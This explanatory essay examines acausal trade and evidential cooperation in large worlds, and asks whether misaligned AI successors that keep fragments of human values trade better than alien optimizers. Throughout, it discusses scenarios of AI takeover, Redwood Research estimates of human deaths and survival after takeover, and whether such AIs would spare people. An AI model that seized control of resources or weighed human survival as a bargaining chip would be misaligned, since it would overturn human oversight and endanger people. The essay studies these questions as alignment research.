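# How overlap between AI successors' values and human values changes the gains from acausal trade

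## Acausal trade and the AI successors one might trade with

Acausal trade is mutually beneficial action by agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other, each acting on its reasoning about what the other will do. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The usual example is two civilizations too far apart to ever exchange signals. Each controls its own stars and matter and has preferences about what happens elsewhere, so each could do something the other would like. *Acausal trade*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that they would have to cooperate without reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Each cooperates, if at all, because it expects the other to predict its behavior.

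Many of the agents able to trade in this way may be misaligned successors, which are AIs that have taken control of a civilization's resources and whose values differ from those their creators intended. A commenter on Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023), an essay about the norms that distant civilizations might settle on, reasoned that if Earth runs a high risk of losing control to AI, and Earth is typical of civilizations at its stage, then unaligned AIs may make up most of the "acausal economy". This inference relies on a single civilization whose outcome is still unknown. But if it is roughly right, the expected gain from acausal trade depends heavily on what misaligned successors want. An AI that kept part of its creators' values might be a better partner than one with wholly alien goals, or its almost-right values might make it a rival or worse.

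The answer matters for choices that AI developers could make. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of giving AI systems values closer to human ones even if control over them fails, and gives "weird acausal reasons" as one motive for trying. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers a related plan to shape a possible misaligned AI so that distant AIs would approve of its goals, but finds it very hard to tell which changes would help and which would harm.

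### Cooperation without contact

In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi and Aldred (2024) build the idea up from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can defect by pressing a button that pays herself $1, or cooperate by pressing one that pays the other player $2. They will never meet, nobody will learn what they chose, and each cares only about her own money. Defecting leaves a player $1 better off whatever the other does, but each gets $2 if both cooperate and only $1 if both defect.

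If the second player is an exact copy of the first, the two will reason alike and press the same button. Neither can then exploit the other, and they get either $1 each or $2 each. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about, still recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory, which considers what an agent should expect to happen given that it chooses the act, recommends cooperating. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. The kind of acausal trade discussed here depends on evidential decision theory or a similar theory.

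Exact copies are a special case. Chi and Aldred describe a scale that runs from a copy wearing different-colored shoes, through an identical twin and a random human, to a random intelligent being, AIs included. The link between the two agents' choices weakens along the scale. Acausal influence, q, measures that link as the amount by which one agent's choice changes the probability it should assign to the other making the matching choice. In the two-button game, cooperating brings in an expected 2q dollars and gives up 1 dollar, so it pays when q is above one half, which is a high threshold for a stranger.

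The threshold for q falls as the number of players grows. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on his friends in the 1980s. Twenty people each choose, without conferring, between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Each player ends up with $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. Because a player who gives can gain from nineteen others, the same arithmetic puts the threshold at 5/38, or about 13%.

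This goes much further in a large universe. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of all agents have no correlation with a given chooser. If the chooser's cooperation makes each of the remaining agents 1% more likely to cooperate, and there are a billion of them, the chooser should still expect ten million more cooperators. There would be enough agents if space is infinite, if cosmic inflation produced many bubble universes, or if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. If none of these holds, the case is less certain, and Chi and Aldred disagree about whether a merely large, finite universe would contain enough agents. With so many agents, the absolute size of q matters little, and the dispute is about how much of one's influence falls on agents with different values.

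Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the form of acausal trade based on the idea that one's own choice to help others is evidence that similar distant agents choose likewise. Oesterheld illustrates it with two distant civilizations that have different values. The first cares only about reducing suffering and has almost none left at home. It can work on the remainder and gain 1 unit by its own standards, or it can build a happy society full of art and science and give 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. The second values art and interesting experience and has nearly run out of ways to add more, but its world still contains a great deal of misery that it could easily relieve. Each can do far more for the other's goal than for its own. If they reason about the problem in the same way, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help it.

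An agent that helps another need not be helped by that same agent in return. Chi and Aldred describe three agents who reason alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. No two of them can swap favors. But all three face the same choice between keeping and giving, so if A gives, A should expect C to give as well, and A then gives up $1 and receives $7. ECL therefore works more like a common pool than a series of bargains, so the kinds of successor in the pool matter more than any particular successor. The amount a human civilization can expect to gain depends on who else is in the pool and what they are able and willing to do.

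Participants in acausal trade need universe-wide values, which means caring about what happens everywhere, including places they can never reach. Oesterheld illustrates this with the Namuhs, an invented species that thinks deeply about decision theory but cares only about its own kind. Their bodies could not exist under the physics of this part of the universe, so nobody here can do anything for them. Finnveden sets a stronger requirement: participants must care enough about distant places that a large enough impact there would dominate their choices. Some people's values have a component like this, but Finnveden warns that misaligned AIs may by default lack both universe-wide values and any sympathy for ECL. A successor that wanted only to secure its own hardware could have no reason to trade even if it owned a galaxy.

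### A common goal for all participants

Willingness to help leaves open how much help to give, and to whom. Oesterheld proposes that all participants adopt one and the same goal, a weighted sum of everybody's utility functions:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Each uᵢ scores how well an outcome satisfies participant i, and each λᵢ is that participant's weight. The weighted-sum form comes from a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If participants have ordinary utility functions, and the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every participant likes it at least as much, then the compromise must be a weighted sum. Such a sum also suits agents who cannot confer, because every civilization can raise the total by acting in its own region without knowing what the others are doing, as long as each participant's score adds up what happens in each region.

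Harsanyi's theorem would allow a participant to put all the weight on its own values. Oesterheld argues that the weights should be impartial, and a small example shows why. Two civilizations in matching positions can each produce either 10 units of what they themselves value or 11 units of what the other values. If both produce for themselves, each gets 10 units, whereas if both maximize the equally weighted sum, each gets 11. But if each gives its own units 1.5 times the weight, producing for itself scores 15 against 11, so both do that and get only 10 units. Any extra weight on one's own values prevents some mutually beneficial trades of this kind.

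Oesterheld acknowledges that this argument assumes a symmetrical case in which the two are perfectly correlated. He is "moderately confident" that every biased compromise wastes something, but he has no formal proof. Setting the weights is harder still, because utility has no natural unit. If every participant's utilities were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and added up, a millionaire who compromised with a beggar would give up half her fortune and get little back. Oesterheld would rather choose the weights so that every participant expects the same gain from the compromise, perhaps in proportion to the resources it brings. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* develops this idea into a joint policy for unequal participants that shares the gains fairly and that each expects to benefit from by its own values. Similarly, a successor that controls many galaxies has no reason to accept an offer that ignores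 its wealth.

### From aligned successors to alien optimizers

An AI successor is "aligned" if it has the values its creators intended, and "misaligned" if it does not. If a distant species builds an AI that runs its region of space as the species would have wanted, trading with the AI amounts to trading with the species, so Finnveden does not put such AIs in a separate category. If the species cared about things humans are indifferent to, its aligned AI will too.

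A partial-value successor has some of its creators' values but lacks others. For example, if the creators cared about happiness and close relationships, and the AI inherited only their concern for happiness, its galaxies would hold enormous numbers of contented beings living in isolation.

Near-miss values resemble human values more closely, but the remaining difference may still matter greatly. The standard example, which Oesterheld quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a mind that has almost all human values except boredom and spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. Because this mind also lacks a component of human values, the near-miss and partial-value categories overlap. If one counts components, its values are about as close to human values as a misaligned AI's could be, and Yudkowsky uses it to show that a future can lose nearly all its worth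 through one omission. Oesterheld does not go that far. He thinks a universe of repetitive happiness is dull but still much better than one full of suffering, though he allows that his own priority for preventing suffering may influence this judgment.

The alien optimizer, whose goals have nothing in common with human values, is the case with the least overlap. Oesterheld gives the example of a queen who rules one universe and wants as many paperclips as possible, and a king who rules another and wants as many staples as possible. Each has a hundred tons of steel. They reason identically but gain nothing by trading, because each ton the queen makes into staples is a ton she can't make into paperclips, and the paperclips the king makes in return only replace the ones she gave up. Similar reasoning is therefore not enough for a gain from trade. One side must also be able to provide something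 more efficiently than the other, or their goals must be compatible enough to pursue together. Oesterheld expects at least one of these conditions to hold in most real cases.

Nobody knows how misaligned successors would be spread along this scale, since there are none to examine yet. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, attributes the common belief that futures under unaligned AI would be nearly worthless to the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer, and questions the assumption that such AIs would have alien or random preferences. Aldred, by contrast, expects the values of misaligned AIs to be closer than those of biological civilizations to an even spread over all possible values.

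A partial-value successor keeps some of its creators' values, but those creators were mostly not human. The values it keeps are of interest to humans only if its creators' values overlapped with human ones. Oesterheld sketches two possible maps of the values of evolved species. If those values fill one fairly compact region, a fragment inherited from another species has a fair chance of being something that humans care about too. If they form small clusters that are far apart, most partial-value successors would look as foreign to humans as the paperclip queen does. Oesterheld offers the maps as illustrations and claims no factual basis for where he places anything on them.

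### Two reasons to welcome a partner

A distant AI might benefit humans because it shares some of their goals, or because it does something for them in return. Default value is how much the AI's use of its resources is worth to humans without trade. The gain from trade is the additional value humans get from cooperation.

A thought experiment by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Chi and Aldred quote, illustrates the difference between default value and gain from trade. Ngo imagines two descendants of human society, one devoted to individual happiness and the other to meaningful relationships. The leader of the happiness society could add relationships while losing little happiness, but cares too little about them to do so. If the other society offered a deal in which each spent 10% of its time on the other's values, both would be much better off. For an observer who cares about both goods,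 the happy but solitary society has default value even without a deal, and the relationships it adds under the deal are gain from trade.

A partner can offer the second benefit without the first. In Critch's version of the standard story, one civilization values animal welfare and another values beautiful paperclips. The animal-welfare civilization makes some paperclips, and in exchange the paperclip civilization gives some animals happy lives. Without the trade, the paperclip civilization would have done nothing for the other, because it has no interest in animals.

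Value overlap is how much humans care about a gain to another agent's values, as a fraction of how much they care about an equal gain to their own. More overlap should make the outcome without trade better for humans, unless value is fragile and a near miss spoils it. The effect on the gain from trade is much less obvious. Overlap can supply a shared good, which both partners value even if each would prefer something else when acting alone, so both can gain by producing it together. But overlap can also leave less for trade to improve. Chi and Aldred note that close copies of humanity in other branches of the universe might respond strongly to human choices but have little to add, partly because they have less power than a superintelligent AI and partly because what they do by default is already quite good by human standards. They suggest that a misaligned superintelligence may have the most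 power to help but be the hardest to influence.

Weighing these effects differently leads to three positions. The first is that successors with some human values are better partners, because some of what they do is already good and cooperating on things both sides value requires little sacrifice. The second is that alien optimizers are equally good partners, because what a partner does in exchange depends on its resources and reasoning, and very different values may make more mutually beneficial trades possible. The third is that almost-right values make a partner a rival or a danger, because an AI that partly shares human concerns may compete for the same trades, or may produce what humans most want to avoid, either by mistake or as a threat.

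## The case that successors with some human values are better partners

People who hold this position think partial-value successors are better than successors with no human values, though not necessarily good outcomes. On their view, if AIs have taken over many distant civilizations, humans should hope that those AIs kept some of what humans care about. Besides default value and shared goods, supporters can point out that such an AI may be able to serve a modest human concern with almost no loss to its own goals, and that its goals are easier to guess.

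### What the successor does anyway

The simplest of these advantages is default value, which does not depend on acausal trade, so someone who thinks ECL is a mistake can accept it and reject the rest of the case.

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, guesses at the average value overlap with other evolved civilizations. He sees one chance in three that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as caring about pleasure, and supposes that a third of evolved civilizations would then care about the same thing. Otherwise his values will be complex, and the overlap would be perhaps 10%. The average, f, is then

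f = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10% ≈ 18%

Finnveden calls his own inputs terrible, and they leave out civilizations run by misaligned AIs, so the figure for successors that keep only some of their creators' values could be quite different. If what matters is simple, a successor that kept only its creators' love of pleasure might have kept everything humans would want from it. But the creators' values overlap little with human values if what matters is complex, even before the AI loses any of them.

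The same model shows how overlap combines with the reasons ECL gives for helping others. Let a be the average acausal influence humans have on other civilizations, weighted by how far those civilizations share human values, and let b be the average weighted by how far they do not. If the other civilizations face a similar choice, a benefit to a randomly chosen civilization is worth this fraction of an equal benefit to human values:

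f + (1 − f) × b/a

The first term is there with or without ECL. ECL adds the second, which shrinks if humans have less influence on agents unlike themselves. Finnveden guesses that b/a is about one third, which makes the total about 0.45. With the same ratio, the total would be 0.33 with no overlap and 0.67 with an overlap of one half. It rises with overlap because shared values count in full and values that humans do not share are discounted.

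But if b equals a, the total is 1 whatever f is, so overlap doesn't matter. This part of the case therefore depends on human choices being better evidence about agents with similar values than about agents with different ones. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, finds it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, b/a is small and overlap accounts for most of the total.

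A more hopeful informal estimate is that a partly utilitarian AI might be about half as valuable, by utilitarian standards, as a fully utilitarian one. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, so to them two equally happy galaxies are twice as good as one. Most other things people want do not scale with resources in this way, and a few planets might provide nearly all of them. An AI with both kinds of value could set aside those planets and devote almost everything else to well-being. Even if it also had a second goal that required as many resources as utilitarianism, it could give each goal half the universe, and utilitarians would still get half of what they wanted.

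The estimate applies only to AIs in which utilitarianism has real weight. Such an AI can be pictured as a "moral parliament" in which each value has delegates in proportion to its importance, and utilitarians hold more than a tenth of the seats. If a few planets would satisfy all the other delegates, even 5% of the seats might secure more than half of what utilitarians want. The person who proposed the estimate also claimed that partly utilitarian AIs are several times more likely than fully utilitarian ones, because developers face pressure to build systems that many people can accept. If both the estimate and this claim are right, partly utilitarian AIs would account for more of the expected value of the future than fully utilitarian ones. The same person later became less sure of the claim about likelihood.

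The main objection is that an AI with mixed goals may not divide its resources between them. If it maximizes a weighted sum of two goals, and progress on each is proportional to the resources used, it will devote everything to whichever goal adds more to the sum per star. The same can happen if the AI weighs its goals through a kind of parliament and lets the majority's policy govern everything. Critics also doubt that an AI optimizing for anything besides well-being would produce much of it. By one rough calculation, an AI that used all available energy to create good experiences would produce about 10¹⁵ times as much value as one that settled for ten billion happy humans around each star. An AI with partly utilitarian values could therefore produce half of the ideal value or almost none, depending on how it resolves conflicts between its goals.

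### Goods that both sides want

To produce a shared good, each partner gives up only the difference in value between its favorite use of the resources and the shared one. If a star is worth 10 units to humans when used as they like best and 8 when used for the shared good, they lose 2 units by choosing the shared good. They would lose all 10 by filling the star's orbit with paperclips. A smaller sacrifice also means that cooperation is worthwhile with less acausal influence, provided that the return does not shrink by as much.

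Finnveden describes a case in which two factions, A and B, compete for influence. A supporter of A on Earth can put effort into beating B or into something both factions value, such as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. On some distant planet, a supporter of B faces the same choice with the roles reversed. If the supporter on Earth chooses the common project, A loses a little influence on Earth. But the choice is evidence that the distant supporter of B will do the same, which would leave A with a little more influence there. The changes in influence partly cancel, and both factions benefit from the common project in both places.

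Some components of human values may have far more supporters than others. Some people think a good future has to get many complicated and specifically human things right, whereas a future full of suffering is bad whatever else it contains. If they are correct, many more agents across the universe will share their concern about suffering than their idea of a good future. Finnveden takes a person's influence on each goal to be the number of actors who share it, weighted by their power, multiplied by the average correlation between their choices and that person's. Suppose ten times as many actors share the person's view of suffering, but their choices correlate with the person's half as strongly on average. The value of working against suffering then rises by a factor of

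10 × ½ = 5

relative to work on the good future. This does not mean that there will be five times less suffering. It means that a decision to work against suffering is evidence of five times as much matching effort elsewhere as a decision to work on the good future would be. A partial-value successor that lost most of its creators' ideals but still disliked suffering could be one of the ten, if its choices correlate with human choices at all.

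Finnveden chose the numbers only for illustration, and says he has thought less about this implication of ECL than about the others he lists. The result depends on how quickly correlation falls as values diverge. DiGiovanni's view, which supports the argument from default value, counts against this one, because most of the ten share only part of the person's values. But the multiplier cannot fall below 1 if everyone who shares the person's idea of a good future also shares the view of suffering. Those close allies are then among the ten, so even if the other nine-tenths did not correlate with the person at all, the average correlation would be one tenth of the allies' own. Concentrating on the widely shared component might then gain nothing, but it would not reduce the person's influence.

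### Small fragments and the dispute over slight kindness

Human values that are far too weak to determine how an AI uses a galaxy can still matter a great deal if they are resource-satiable, meaning that a small share of resources satisfies them almost fully. The usual example is an AI that leaves its creators a small utopia. In *Project Ideas* (2024), a series from the research organization Forethought, Finnveden notes that one solar system is a negligible part of what such an AI could reach. The AI could probably also use few resources to monitor its creators and stop them from ever competing with it, without making them much less happy.

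*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers the more modest goal of keeping humans alive while the AI's industry expands. It estimates that this would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually control. Keeping people only as uploads, which are digital emulations of their brains, might mean giving up about a trillionth.

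The creators would care enormously about that billionth, but whether distant actors would care depends on their values. Finnveden points out that ECL gives an AI a reason to spare its creators only if some of those actors would rather see young civilizations survive than have the same resources go to something else. Many humans might have this preference, but someone who wants as much well-being as possible would consider the survival of one solar system negligible.

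People who study AI risk disagree about whether misaligned AIs would have even this much kindness, meaning a willingness to use some resources to help weaker existing agents get what they want. Optimists note that humanity probably devotes more than a millionth of its resources to protecting weaker creatures, even though evolution did not select for kindness directly. They argue that evolution and training both tend to produce minds with many messy, separate preferences. The more preferences a mind has, and the more independent they are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of their total weight falls on kindness. Devoting so few resources to kindness would hardly handicap the mind, so there would be little selection pressure against it.

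Skeptics reply that humans are a single example, and that any species may mistake its own quirks for universal traits. It would be silly to expect AIs to love art just because humans do. Optimists answer that any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will be kind, so humans aren't asking only because they are kind themselves. Skeptics also list accidents that may have made humans kind, such as the need to trade favors and the habit of understanding others through empathy. Optimists think the length of this list supports their view, because if many unrelated factors each add some kindness, other minds will probably have some of their own. Anyone confident that AIs' kindness will fall below a trillionth has to expect AIs to be a million times less kind than humans, the only example available.

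Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue against this conclusion in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from their surroundings as freely as humans do. Their main objection, which would hold even if AIs did, is that an AI's preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature would still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. Giving an AI some human values is also not the same as giving it all of them at a low weight.

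Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could care about people getting what they want in many ways, most of them bad for people. It might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold humanity to the morals of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all life forms equally and build a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

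The optimists think this greatly overstates how hard kindness is. They argue that most people who tried to help a weaker species would ask its members what they wanted, notice that they objected to dying, and try something else. Doing this takes some respect for the species' choices, but not a complete theory of what is good for it. This argument answers the crudest failures reasonably well, such as killing the people one means to help, but it is weaker against slow distortion, where people agree to each change and end up somewhere they would never have chosen.

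Another objection is that slight kindness may lose to stronger preferences. Humans spend some money on animal welfare but far more on meat, milk and eggs, so cows can fare badly even though human kindness exceeds one part in a million. Caring slightly about something also differs from spending a small share of one's resources on it. An AI might prefer that humans survive but value their survival less than one extra galaxy. It would then let them die if saving them meant giving up a galaxy, even if it owned a billion others. The hopeful conclusion requires an AI that either sets aside a small budget for kindness or cares enough about human survival to give up the resources needed to ensure it.

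Competition might also eliminate slight kindness toward humans. If many AIs race for resources and build successors, those that devote nothing to humans may come to dominate. The optimists reply that an AI with long-term aims can gain power first and be kind later, and that giving up a millionth of its resources barely slows it down. This works only while kindness takes few resources. In an all-out race that boiled the oceans, keeping humans alive could require huge shelters, and a millionth of an AI's resources might not be enough to build them. The outcome then depends on whether the AIs learn to coordinate before the race gets that far.

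Redwood Research estimates about an 85% chance that AIs that have taken over will have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. It also gives about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are locked in competition, or never get around to such a minor priority. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and prevents the AIs' industrial expansion from killing people. This figure excludes deaths during the takeover itself, which small motivations would do little to prevent.

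The 85% includes both AIs that inherited some kindness and AIs that spare humans as part of a trade with aliens or with humans elsewhere. A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and assigned only about 1% to preferences the AI acquired in training. There is too little evidence to choose between these estimates. On the commenter's figures, though, the creators' hope rests almost entirely on trade rather than on the AI sharing some human values.

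### Knowing what a partner wants

Acausal traders cannot ask each other what they want. An AI that wanted to benefit distant trading partners would have to decide whether they were more likely to care about humans, octopuses or undisturbed rocks. The problem is worst when the partner could value anything.

Humans can study the values that other humans hold. Finnveden observes that at least one evolved species is known to have come to care about these values, and that one can serve them by supporting the people who hold them and taking those people's advice. With aliens, one can only make basic guesses, such as that they prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbors to hostile ones. An AI successor with some human values, built by human-like creators, falls in between. Nobody can consult it, but its goals may include values that humans already know.

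Matolcsi (2024) argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that acausal deals could give an unaligned AI reason to spare humans. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, some branches of history split from this one around the release of ChatGPT. Humans won control of the future in some of them, and various AIs did in others. These winners could make a first deal among themselves, because they share most of their past and might all see this group as the obvious one to start with. They could then add partners from branches that split earlier, and eventually from places with no common history. Each step would be harder, because the traders would have to predict less familiar minds and agree on whom to include.

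This argument favors partners with a familiar origin more than partners with familiar values. A paperclip maximizer that escaped from a laboratory in a neighboring branch might be easier to predict than a gentle AI built by another species, since humans know how the laboratory trained its systems. Paperclips are also easy to make once humans know that a partner wants them. Sharing some human values helps mainly by narrowing the search for what a partner wants, because there are far fewer fragments of human values than possible goals.

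The advantage may also be temporary. Finnveden expects future actors to know far more than present-day humans about which values exist in the universe, and a superintelligence might predict alien minds well enough that familiarity hardly matters. Nearby branches may also contain few human survivors with anything to trade. The commenter who doubted Redwood Research's estimate thought that if AI kills humanity here, the same causes will probably kill it in most of those branches.

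### Giving an AI partial values on purpose

If successors with some human values are better partners, developers might try to give their AIs such values as insurance against losing control. In Forethought's series, Finnveden is skeptical of this plan. Human values seem complex, and he cannot see how developers could give an AI a significant share of them without also being able to make it corrigible (willing to accept correction) or otherwise safe. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. They argue that engineers skilled enough to build it could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished the job.

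Finnveden doubts that AIs would share a large part of human values, but he thinks some simpler traits could be common under certain kinds of training, including a lack of spite and some desire for humans to do well by their own standards. He also lists traits that would make an AI easier to deal with even if it shared no human values, such as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls porous values, which others can easily satisfy.

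Developers could still pass on some human values by accident, since they train AIs on human writing. But if Finnveden is right, few misaligned successors will have most of their creators' values, because developers who could do that would usually have built an aligned AI instead. Misaligned successors with any human values would more often have a simple one, such as a dislike of suffering or a weak preference that their creators do well. The arguments from widely shared and resource-satiable values would still apply to these successors, but the estimate that a partly utilitarian AI is worth half as much as a fully utilitarian one would apply only if the simple value were a strong concern for well-being.

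## The case that alien optimizers are just as good to trade with

People who hold this position can accept that an AI with some human values will do more good when left to itself, but they deny that it makes a better trading partner. Both sides gain from trade when they want different things, and a human civilization and a paperclip maximizer want very different things. On this view, an AI's worth as a trading partner depends on whether others can satisfy it using few resources and whether it is willing to trade.

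Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how groups with different moral views might share the future, gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny part of the world's wealth but could still acquire most of the coins, because most owners would rather have his money. If they shared his passion, the coins would be harder to buy.

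### Wants that others can satisfy cheaply

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) describes how developers might build an AI that is unusually easy to trade with, as a fallback in case they can't give an AI human values in time. They would add a porous value to the AI's goals, meaning one that concerns a large region of space but leaves almost all of it free for other uses. For example, the AI might want every region the size of the observable universe to contain a "cookie", such as a particular data file of about a megabyte. It can't put files in regions it will never reach, but an AI that lives there could make one using very few resources. The first AI should therefore be willing to give distant AIs some influence over its own galaxies in return for cookies.

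Leaving out some details, the AI would maximize

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where U₁ measures success at its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose the developers meant U₁ to capture human values but got a paperclip maximizer by mistake. It controls 10¹¹ galaxies, γ is 0.1, and no alien AI would build a cookie without payment. By Bostrom's figures, the AI would give up as many as 10⁹ galaxies to persuade 1% of alien AIs to build one. He then assumes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of this surplus, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1% of the influence within that group:

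10⁹ × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,000

A thousand galaxies would still go to humans.

The formula supports an offer smaller than 10⁹ galaxies. With γ at 0.1, a rise of 0.01 in U₂ multiplies the AI's utility by 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001, which makes up for losing about one galaxy in a thousand, or 10⁸ in all. An offer of 10⁹ would require a γ of 1. With γ at 0.1, the same steps leave humans 100 galaxies. The difference hardly matters for resource-satiable values.

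The paperclip maximizer in this example doesn't need human values, but humans benefit only if the values of some alien AIs overlap with theirs. Humans get their galaxies because some of the alien AIs that build cookies care about people, or about the species that create AIs, and use part of their gains from the trade to help them. If every alien AI were indifferent to humans, the same trade would still happen, but humans would get nothing.

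A surviving human civilization elsewhere would not need help from a partial-value successor, because it could build a cookie itself and choose how to use the resources it received in return. If ten thousand civilizations did this and together captured 1% of the 10⁸ galaxies, each would decide how to use a hundred galaxies in exchange for one small file. A partial-value successor seems unlikely to offer better terms.

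Those terms get worse as more civilizations accept them. With enough cookie builders, each one's share of the influence falls until it is barely worth the resources needed to make the file, so Bostrom suggests limiting the AI's interest to the nearest alien AIs. Also, if many AIs want cookies, each may expect its cookies to exist whether or not it gives anything in return. To prevent this free-riding, the AI could count only cookies that others built specifically to trade with it.

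Bostrom explains why making the cookie a record of the human genome would not reserve the bargain for AIs with human-like creators. In a small universe, probably no other species has human DNA, so no alien AI could find the recipe. In a universe large enough to contain such species, other young civilizations would have used almost every other plausible genome as a cookie. An AI could then write out nearly any genome and expect that some newly built AI somewhere wanted it, so the recipe would not single out human-like partners. Developers might do better to filter alien AIs by how they originated, if some origins tend to produce friendlier values.

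However, somebody has to build porosity into the optimizer. Bostrom notes that an ordinary paperclip maximizer may have no interest in acausal trade, perhaps because it values only paperclips that it caused to exist, or because it ignores far-fetched hypotheses about its own situation. Even if it cares about paperclips everywhere, making them uses up matter. By default, then, an alien optimizer's wants take substantial resources to satisfy, and trade may have to rely on humans having wants that take few.

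### Dividing the universe between two sets of values

In Forethought's main example of such a bargain, most people have fairly ordinary ideas of a good future, and a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia while the utilitarians used all the other reachable galaxies for theirs. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, possibly even if one began with much less power. A newsletter essay from Forethought proposes a similar deal, in which current values govern nearby space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

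An alien optimizer could take the utilitarians' place in a trade with people who have resource-satiable values. A paperclip maximizer would lose almost nothing by giving up one galaxy in 10¹¹, and those people would lose little by letting it have the rest. The two sides might also gain because they want different natural resources, differ in how soon they want them, or accept different amounts of risk.

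Partners whose basic goals don't overlap can sometimes use the same resources to serve both sides. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good.

Similar values may even reduce the gains from trade. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would probably each gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other.

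Bargains are much harder to strike when each side values its billionth galaxy as much as its first, as a total utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer do. Forethought thinks large mutual gains are especially unlikely in this case, because the best arrangement of matter by one side's values will probably be almost worthless by the other's. Since trade would add so little, the outcome would depend mainly on what each side controlled beforehand. The case for alien optimizers is therefore much stronger for people who want a good life for a limited population than for people who want as much well-being as possible.

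Forethought adds other conditions for trade to bring about a nearly ideal future. Some of the people with power must hold the right moral view, majorities must not ban what minorities value most, and groups must not carry out value-destroying threats. If society can prevent such threats, Forethought expects compromise to fall short only if, on the right moral view, more resources are always better. Timing also matters, because people who would settle for a modest share now might keep wanting more once they were very rich.

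All this concerns groups that can meet, bargain and have a superintelligence enforce their contracts. Distant civilizations can do none of these things. The potential gains from trade between them may be just as large, but may be much harder to collect.

### Caring about different places

Two agents that always want more resources and have no goal in common can still gain from trade if they care about different parts of the universe. Suppose humans want happiness and an alien optimizer wants paperclips. Each controls 100 galaxies and cares twice as much about what happens in the other's region as in its own. Each gets 100 units of value if both use their galaxies for their own goals, and 200 if both use them for the other's goals.

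Such differences are plausible because an agent that cares about an infinite universe may have to give some places more weight than others to compare its options at all, and two agents need not choose the same weights. Agents can also weight times differently. Bostrom points out that an AI that valued early paperclips more than late ones would trade with AIs that arose before it to get them to make some. He warns that a strong preference for earlier paperclips would make the AI focus on extremely early partners, whose values may be unusual.

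This kind of trade requires the two sides to disagree about where value matters most, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether they agree about what is valuable. In one informal estimate, perhaps half the value of a future under misaligned AI comes from acausal trade and half from what the AI itself wants. The person who made the estimate thought trade might be the larger source because of different preferences over different universes, but was wildly uncertain about the size of the gains.

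### Choosing successors by how they cooperate

If an AI's willingness to trade matters more than its goals, people deciding which AI to build should ask how it would treat a civilization in their own position. In a thought experiment alignment researchers have used to develop this idea, a civilization simulates evolution until an intelligent species appears, lets it reach a level slightly below the civilization's own, then shows it the real world and hands over control. If every civilization did this, they would in effect swap places, each giving up its own world and gaining the world of a civilization that had simulated it. The proposer thinks everyone should prefer this swap to a 10% chance of extinction.

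A selfish species could keep its own world and accept another, so the simulators would test the species and release it only if it would have run the same scheme. Cooperative civilizations would then swap with one another, and selfish ones would be left out of the exchange. If only one species in ten passed, finding a suitable one would take about ten times as much simulation, but the argument would otherwise be much the same.

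Even a civilization that follows causal decision theory has a reason to consider the scheme. It can't be sure that it isn't a simulated species under test, and if it is, it gets out of the simulation by cooperating.

The test is hard to pin down because it defines a cooperative species as one that would release only other cooperative species. A species that would release others regardless of whether they were cooperative would fail, since giving it control would amount to giving control to a random civilization. One critic doubted that humans could predict an alien society accurately, and thought that anyone who could might be able to align an AI by similar means. The proposer replied that simulators able to rerun evolution could observe the aliens under many conditions and recruit some of them to explain how their society makes decisions.

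This may not favor partners regardless of their goals, because the species would have evolved much as humans did and would have to be willing to take a risk for strangers. Another critic argued that people who would hand the universe to such a species must already expect it to have roughly human values. The proposer agreed that similar origins make a good successor more likely, but doubted that an accidental overlap in goals would be worth much. If an AI created objects for its own reasons and they turned out to be conscious, their lives would probably contain little of value because nobody was trying to make them good.

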